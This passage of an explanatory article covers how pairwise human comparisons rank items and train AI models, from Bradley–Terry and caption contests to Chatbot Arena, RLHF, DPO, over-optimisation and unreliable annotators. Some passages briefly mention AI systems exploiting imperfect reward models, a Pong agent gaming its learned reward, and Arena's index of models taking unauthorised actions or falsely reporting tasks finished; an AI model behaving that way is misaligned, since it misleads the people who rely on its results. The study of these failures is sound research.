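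| Majority | A | B | C |

Suppose people compare three photographs in pairs, and the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Any ranking of the three photographs goes against at least one of these majorities. The French philosopher Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

Each photograph wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It would give the same scores if the photographs were identical and everybody had chosen at random.

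The scores alone can't show which of these happened, but the original comparisons can if there are enough of them. With 100 people of each type, every pair would split 200 to 100. Random choices would almost never produce a split so far from 150 to 150, so the shelter would know that a single scale doesn't fit the choices. It could then rank the photographs separately for each type of person, if it had recorded who made each choice.

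### Matchin and beliefs about taste

In Matchin, a game that Severin Hacker and Luis von Ahn presented in 2009, two players saw the same two pictures, and each clicked on the one they thought the other would prefer. They scored points if they chose the same picture. Tens of thousands of people played, and the game turned millions of these comparisons into a ranking of pictures.

The points give players a reason to pay attention, but a match is much weaker evidence than in the ESP Game. Two strangers rarely type the same word by accident, but two people clicking at random on one of two pictures will match half the time.

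The game rewards players for guessing what others will choose, which can differ from what those people prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of players prefer a storm to a kitten, but 80% believe that other people prefer kittens. The kitten will win 80% of the comparisons. Players who click on it will usually score, so nothing in the game will correct their mistaken belief. Adding more players won't help, because the mistake is a shared bias rather than random noise.

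Players' own taste probably still affected their answers. Hacker and von Ahn could predict a player's gender with high probability from choices on a small set of pictures, which would be difficult if everybody had guessed the same average preference. But men and women may also have had different beliefs about their partners, so this doesn't show how much of the ranking reflects taste. Participants in the photograph study by Abe and colleagues predicted one another's ratings poorly, which is another reason for caution.

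A shelter choosing a picture for its website could use either kind of answer as a rough guide. To train a program on what visitors like, it should ask visitors which picture they themselves prefer.

### Asking more about the promising items

Asking about every item equally often is wasteful if the aim is to find the best few. A *New Yorker* caption contest has almost 18 million possible pairs of captions, so voters rate captions individually instead, as "unfunny" (1), "somewhat funny" (2) or "funny" (3). *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports eight years of these ratings, 284 million in all, for more than 2.2 million captions. The average caption scored 1.21. Even the ten best in each contest averaged 1.82, a little below "somewhat funny".

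The algorithm that chooses each visitor's captions has to show those that are doing well while still giving new ones a chance. In its standard form, it gives each caption a priority equal to its average rating plus an allowance for uncertainty:

√(2 × ln(4*N*²) ÷ *N*)

Here *N* is the number of ratings the caption has received so far. The next visitor sees the caption with the highest priority.

Suppose the leading caption averages 1.8 after 821 ratings. Adding its allowance of 0.19 gives it a priority of 1.99. A caption that averages 1.2 after 20 ratings has an allowance of 0.86 and a priority of 2.06, so the algorithm shows it first in case its early ratings were low by chance. If it still averages 1.2 after 85 ratings, its priority falls to 1.69 and the algorithm shows the leader instead.

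The top 5% of captions received an average of 821 ratings and the bottom half about 85. Zhang and colleagues' slides about the dataset give 1,000 to 5,000 ratings for the leading contenders and fewer than 100 for captions unlikely to win. Contests averaged 6,044 captions and 779,000 ratings, so the bottom half still received about a third of all ratings. That is roughly as many as the top 5% received, because the bottom half contains ten times as many captions.

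Collecting more ratings for the leading captions works well for choosing a winner, but it makes the data unevenly reliable for training. If individual ratings vary equally for leading and low-ranked captions, a mean score from 85 ratings is about three times as uncertain as one from 821. The order near the top is fairly reliable, but much of the order in the bottom half is due to chance.

The averages of weak captions also tend to be slightly too low. A caption that is unlucky early on stops appearing, so few later ratings can correct its average. A lucky caption gets many more ratings, and its average soon falls to about the right level.

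To avoid training on chance differences, Zhang and colleagues used only pairs whose average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. They describe these as standard deviations of people's scores, but on a scale from 1 to 3 almost no pair could then qualify. They must mean the standard error of each average, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the smallest gap that qualifies is:

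- 0.09 points for two captions with 821 ratings each
- 0.21 points for one with 821 and one with 85
- 0.28 points for two with 85 each

Such pairs can teach a model to tell strong captions from weak ones, and sometimes one strong caption from another. They teach it much less about what makes one weak caption slightly better than another. The data also leave out some of the worst entries, because before the public sees the captions, the magazine's staff remove any that are offensive, contain personal information or aren't funny.

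### Ranking language models by votes

Developers use the same methods to rank language models, since no answer key can show which of two replies is more helpful. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users.

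The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts scores after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits the scores to all the votes at once. The scores look like chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of votes against it, and one 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

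Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and argued that the site favoured large companies. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They objected mainly to private testing, which let a company enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the one with the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

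Picking the highest of several scores favors versions that got lucky. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

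Arena replied that the uncertainty ranges of these two scores overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from noise by picking the higher score and hiding the lower one.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing 20 versions and found a gain of about 50 points, although a summary box in their paper gives 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen how much the simulated versions differed, and that this determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived.

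These figures seem to measure different things. If Arena means 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, luck alone should add roughly 14 points, which is close to its estimate. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also includes real differences between versions, which new votes would not remove.

Arena approves of companies using the site to find their best model. This is reasonable as long as voters on the site want the same things as other users. But a company can also pick or train a version to suit these particular voters. In April 2025, LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison complained that the operators' first reply to the paper ignored companies publishing their best score and hiding the others.

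Singh and colleagues also objected to how often Arena shows different models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Comparing some models more often than others doesn't necessarily bias Bradley–Terry scores, but it makes the scores of models with few comparisons much less certain, and a new model may rank highly after a few lucky wins. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system that also estimates each score's uncertainty, gave the most consistent rankings in the study.

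Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing, while the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model can still be ranked against a new one through opponents they both faced, but these links weaken as more models disappear. A retired model's score also depends on the questions people were asking when it was active.

Companies receive the questions that users ask their models and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers. The test's rankings normally agree closely with the site's, but that doesn't prove that a model trained this way would win as many human votes.

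### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena did not accept all the criticisms, but it promised that when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, which should remove most of the luck from the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private score and a limit of about three versions at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, the leaderboard includes only models that are generally available to the public, so it leaves out the scores of versions that a company never releases.

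Arena's rankings are now easier to check because it has released the code that calculates them and part of the data. It also shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, so readers can see when a difference of four places means very little.

The formula has become more complicated. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both advantages by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula. If two models are equally good but the left-hand answer wins 54% of the time, the left-position term accounts for the extra four percentage points, and neither model's score changes.

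Arena has also started to rank models by more than votes. Its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, opened in June 2026 and uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures that a user comparing only two final answers could easily miss, such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished.

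## How human comparisons train a model

The Bradley–Terry formula can rank a fixed list of items, such as forty photographs. A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers, most of which nobody will compare. To train it on people's comparisons, developers need a way to extend those comparisons to new answers.

Class labels don't need this extra step, because a label such as "dog" is itself the output the model should learn to give. A comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and the answer the model should give may be one no annotator has seen.

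### From a choice to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. One post came from a 20-year-old man who wanted tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day. One model's summary mentioned that it was his first date, and another's didn't. An annotator comparing the two would first read both summaries without seeing the post and write down what each seemed to mean, which exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. She would then mark on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure she was.

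Suppose she chooses the summary that mentions the first date. A *reward model* learns from the post, the two summaries and her choice. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, the summary's score *r*. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the *loss*:

−log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected answer)

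The logarithm is natural. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and 2 gives 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that a program now computes the scores from the text.

If the preferred summary scores 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5, the difference is −0.5. The model therefore gave the annotator's choice a 38% chance, and the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Training raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one, both in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If each score moved by half that amount, they would become 1.31 and 1.19, which would raise the chance to 53% and reduce the loss to 0.63. If the model had already given the choice a 95% chance, the factor would have been only 0.05, so comparisons that the model predicts well barely change it.

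Training can change the two scores only by adjusting the numbers inside the model that produced them, so the scores of other summaries change too. This is how the model learns to score summaries that nobody has judged.

Ranking several answers at once produces more comparisons for the same amount of reading than judging two at a time. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model fitted the answers it had seen too closely, because each answer could appear in up to eight separate training steps. They solved this by using all the pairs from each ranking in a single step.

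### From scores to a changed model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the annotator. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this process for a million summaries, although people had compared only about 65,000 pairs.

Developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts away from its starting point. The full reward for an answer is

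*r* − β × log(*new probability* ÷ *old probability*)

The old probability is the chance that the starting model would write exactly this answer, and the new one is the chance that the current model would. β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. If a summary scores 2.0 and training has made it 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100 ≈ 0.23, which leaves a reward of 1.77. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps answers fairly similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

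RLHF means training several models and generating new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. They started from a known result about the best possible balance between score and drift. At that balance, the probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(*r* ÷ β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the score gives

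*r* = β × log(*new probability* ÷ *old probability*) + *a constant for the question*

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so subtracting one score from the other removes the constant. The reward-model loss then contains nothing but probabilities from the language model:

−log σ(β × log(*new* ÷ *old*, preferred answer) − β × log(*new* ÷ *old*, rejected answer))

Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a β of 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the chance to only 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes to each word's probability can produce this increase, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its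 words. If each answer has 100 words, a change of about 12% per word is enough.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), direct preference optimisation matched or beat RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that one scale can describe the preferences. Its basic form also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so annotators never see the new kinds of answer the model starts to produce.

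### The founding studies

The modern method began with training movement rather than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to produce behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

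Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the program. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as if they had trained on the formula. Results on Atari games, using 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In calculating the loss, the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted chance that a person will prefer either option between 5% and 95%, which limits the effect of one careless answer on training.

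Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours of annotators' time. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. If they ranked one set of answers per prompt, the rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time.

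Annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the summary comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. If every pair has a truly better answer, all pairs are equally hard and people make mistakes independently, two people who are each right about 83% of the time will agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72). About one label in six would then be wrong.

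A perfect reward model would match only 83% of such labels. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other annotators, so they had learned something more general than the preferences of the first group.

How much agreement matters depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' own standards, those who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. The summary annotators seem to be of the first kind, since Stiennon and colleagues trained them to match the researchers' judgements. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). If the annotators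 were meant to represent the public, disagreement might reflect differences of opinion.

Later model reports tend to give less detail about human data. In 2023, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. The 2025 reports on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 describe reward models trained on human preferences, used mainly for general qualities such as helpfulness, alongside automatic checks for tasks with verifiable answers, but neither gives the number of comparisons. Developers now also use a lot of feedback written by other models.

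### Preferences between images

The same method works for programs that generate images from a written description. Pick-a-Pic, a dataset published in 2023, contains more than 500,000 choices made by users of a web app, who typed a description, saw two generated images and chose the one they preferred. A reward model trained on it, PickScore, predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for expert annotators, who had to guess what somebody else wanted.

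ImageReward, also from 2023, is a reward model built from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Its developers then used it to improve an image generator without reinforcement learning. An image is a grid of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so the training program can calculate how each change in the generator would affect the score. Text changes in whole words, which rules out this direct calculation.

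The Human Preference Score (HPS) series shows how quickly these collections have grown. The first version used choices people had made among about 99,000 images on a Discord server. The second used 798,090 choices, and the third, in 2025, used 1.17 million comparisons.

### Random flips and a consistent lean

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a fault in the website flips 20% of all comparisons at random. The flips have the same effect as an unreliable annotator in Crowd-BT, and the 90% preference appears as 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A 60% preference appears as 56%, and 50% stays at 50%. A reward model trained on enough of this data would still score A above B, but by 1.05 instead of 2.20. For closely matched answers, the flips mean it takes nearly three times as many comparisons to establish which is better.

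A consistent bias among annotators can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose annotators would choose a careful answer over a careless one 60% of the time, a score difference of 0.41. If a confident tone adds 1.0 to an answer's apparent score, and only the careless answer sounds confident, the difference becomes −0.59 and the careful answer wins 36% of the time. Collecting more of these comparisons would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

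Stiennon and colleagues found that noisy labels were still useful. Removing the comparisons that annotators were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help. Combining three people's votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one vote per pair to cover more pairs.

### Why optimising magnifies errors

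A reward model with modest errors can be accurate on ordinary answers and still badly misdirect training, because training favors the highest-scoring answers. Some of those answers are very good, and others have scores that are much too high.

The simplest example is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 100 answers then averages about 3.5, and on average half of that is error.

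In this example, true quality still rises as *n* grows, although only half as fast as the score. In practice, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called *over-optimisation*. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models increasingly hard against an early version of their reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

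Measuring it precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. For best-of-*n* sampling, the true gain followed the formula

*d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of drift from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a* ÷ (2*b*) and is gone by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

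Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain such a fall. The errors must have some other pattern. They may be consistently biased, or the scores may become unreliable for unusual answers.

More data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty made the language model drift more slowly but did not improve its true score for a given amount of drift, so stopping training early would have worked as well. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

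Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that a formula Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted the results of direct preference optimisation. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in answer quality.

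Buying more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also used a large reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose in step with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600, and raising it by another 10% would take over 4 million. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted almost equally well.

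The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. But this noise was not systematically biased, and it mostly affected pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found another remedy, to keep asking people about the program's latest behaviour during training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons can correct such errors because people see the behaviour that is earning undeserved scores.

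### Weighting comparisons by reliability

Most training methods treat a pair on which annotators split three to two exactly like one on which all five agreed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, proposed a correction in July 2026 called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. It first applies the Dawid–Skene method to estimate how reliable each annotator is and whether the true result for each pair is a win or a tie. It drops the ties and gives each remaining pair a weight *w*, which multiplies that pair's loss:

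*w* = ½ × (tanh(1 − *H*) + 1)

*H* measures disagreement among the annotators who chose a side, counting reliable annotators more. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they are evenly split. The function tanh is a standard S-shaped curve. With four equally reliable annotators, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if they all agree, 0.59 if they split three to one and 0.50 if they split evenly. Huang and colleagues describe the weight on contentious pairs as minimal, but under this formula an evenly split pair still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

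Tests of the method used two small open models and two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs with several judgements each. The table gives results for direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, after adjusting for length.

| Model and data | Before training | Ordinary training | Reliability-guided training |
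|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues also tried two variants of direct preference optimisation and reported two other scores. Across all 36 results, reliability-guided training did better than ordinary training in 32 and worse in 4, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered a model's score. On HelpSteer2, ordinary training with one variant cut Llama's score on the Arena-Hard test from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability-guided training, the score was 26.1%, still well below its level before training.

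Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing better which pairs to use and which answer to treat as the winner. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Removing the reliability estimates hurt the results more than removing the weights did. Huang and colleagues also report that training was about 19% faster and credit this partly to cleaner data, but the method simply had 19% fewer pairs to process.

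The results depend on how sharply the weights respond to agreement. Changing this setting moved Llama's MultiPref score between 36.1% and 39.1%, a range as wide as the gain. The HelpSteer2 data also don't identify the annotators, so the researchers treated the first judgements on every pair as one person's, the second judgements as another's, and so on. If different people filled these positions, the estimated reliability does not describe any one person.

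Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with annotator identities and the small size of their models. Both of their tests use language models as judges, so the gains don't directly show that people would prefer the new answers. The method also can't correct a bias that most annotators share, because it relies on Dawid–Skene.

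## Random error and systematic bias in crowd judgements

Collecting more judgements cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. Suppose visitors to an animal shelter's website would give a photograph of a dog 6.0 out of 10 on average. Individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2 marks. The rating page also happens to show this photograph larger than the others, which adds half a mark to everybody's rating. The variation is noise and the half mark is bias. The typical error in the average of *n* ratings is

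√(*bias*² + *noise*² ÷ *n*)

| Ratings | Noise left in the average | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 16 ratings, the average would be near 6.5, with a 95% range of about 5.5 to 7.5, which includes the right answer. With 10,000 ratings, the range would narrow to 6.46 to 6.54 and exclude the right answer, so the extra ratings would make the shelter more confident in a wrong number.

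### Wrong labels in finished datasets

The makers of ImageNet found almost no errors when they checked samples of its photographs, but later researchers found many. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, which are collections of labelled items used to score trained models. They used a trained model to flag items with implausible labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in two very large sets, where they checked only a sample. The workers said whether the item matched its label, the model's prediction, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it.

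By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, 2,916 (5.8%) had wrong labels. The real number could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag. But for 597 of the 2,916, most workers said that both labels applied, so the original label was incomplete rather than false.

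In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the same 50,000 photographs with seven trained annotators and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 categories, although the original answer key lists only one for each photograph. Another 3.8% show no object from any category.

One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. Researchers traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The original workers voted on whether the photograph fitted its category, and workers who can't tell the two snakes apart will all say yes. Checkers with the same knowledge would also accept the label, which may partly explain why the ImageNet team measured an accuracy of 99.7%.

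Even careful relabelling leaves doubt about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with those from a 2020 project that also covered the whole test set. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of the photographs according to the new labels, and for 15.7% according to the 2020 labels. For 86% of the photographs, the two projects agree on whether the original label is right, but both judge it wrong for only about 6% ((11.1 + 15.7 − 14) ÷ 2). Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4.

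Wrong labels can also favour some models over others. On the corrected labels, scores rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images, but by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Part of the rise comes from accepting any of several correct answers. The difference between the two groups suggests that models trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling patterns, including the mistakes, and scored points for reproducing them. Northcutt and colleagues had seen something similar among ImageNet models, with larger ones reproducing the label errors more often than smaller ones. Correcting the labels didn't change the models' ranking in 2021, but the researchers calculated that a modest rise in the share of wrong labels would have reversed the order of some models.

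The problem gets worse when researchers build a harder test by keeping only the items that existing models get wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the picture is hard or because the label is wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 different classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a hard test is meant to contain. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built in this way, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label. For ImageNet-A, where people also picked out clear pictures, the estimate is 10%, about the same as for ImageNet itself.

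Checking the items where models disagree with the labels is still an efficient way to find errors, provided that people do the checking. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several language models the questions from fifteen older tests and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. In one arithmetic problem, somebody had 14 bags of cookies and the question was how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. Other questions had no good answer, such as whether a baby in a photograph was wearing socks when nobody could tell. On most of the tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults like these. The method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so mistakes that people and models share are the hardest to find.

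Volkov and colleagues tried to prevent shared mistakes by having annotators study groups of similar categories before labelling, consult expert-checked wildlife photographs, and revisit their work as the rules improved. This process is slow, and the team used it only for the test photographs, not for the far larger training set.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Annotators can also answer carefully without having an opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

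Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to find near-identical items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

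In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that most of the exactly identical items contained nothing to have a preference about. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for PRISM, from about 44,000 pairs, but that count seems to include different answers to similar questions, which may deserve different scores.

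The rate in PluriHarms was 36% (240 of 673), but this too includes some reasonable differences, because the researchers thought one request was more harmful in four of the seven pairs used. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

If people without an opinion answered at random, their answers would be noise that mostly cancels out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in PluriHarms, because inconsistent annotators also tend to be more lenient. They used another measure of inconsistency to show this. After sorting the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the spread of each person's scores within a theme by the spread expected from grouping that person's scores at random. A ratio near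 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

The researchers then simulated small panels of five annotators, as a company with a limited budget might use, and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, however, they count 17 flipped verdicts when the panel came from the consistent half and 11 when it came from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The reported 18.6% is close to the rate for both counts combined, which is 28 flips, or about 18.7%.

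Removing these annotators could also remove a real minority view. Somebody who thinks a few privacy requests are dangerous and the rest are fine will have widely spread scores within that theme, while somebody who condemns them all will look consistent, so the filter can exclude people for making distinctions. The people it removes are also more lenient on average, so the remaining panel will call more requests harmful whether or not the lenient judgements were sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency. The filter therefore probably doesn't single out a particular demographic or political group, but people who share a minority view may not belong to any one such group. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models.

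A fairer test is to ask people the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. A person with an unusual but stable opinion passes, and somebody who answers at random usually fails. On a job of 10,000 judgements, repeating 5% adds 500. The test can't detect an annotator who misunderstands the question the same way each time. Offering "unsure" as an answer also helps, as long as annotators don't lose pay for choosing it.

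Asking people to explain their choices is a weaker check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that the annotator had a good reason when choosing. The missed swaps don't show that the original choices were meaningless, because people can choose sensibly and then forget an unfamiliar text.

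### Instructions, order and working conditions

When people have no firm preference, minor details of the task can determine their choice. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nobody gave position as a reason.

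Designers can deal with position bias by randomising which answer appears on the left. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and being on the left adds four percentage points to an answer's share. If A is always on the left, it wins 64% of the time. If each answer is on the left in half of the comparisons, A wins 64% of one half and 56% of the other, which averages to 60%. Randomising doesn't make any single judgement better, but it turns the bias into random error, which designers can reduce by collecting more comparisons.

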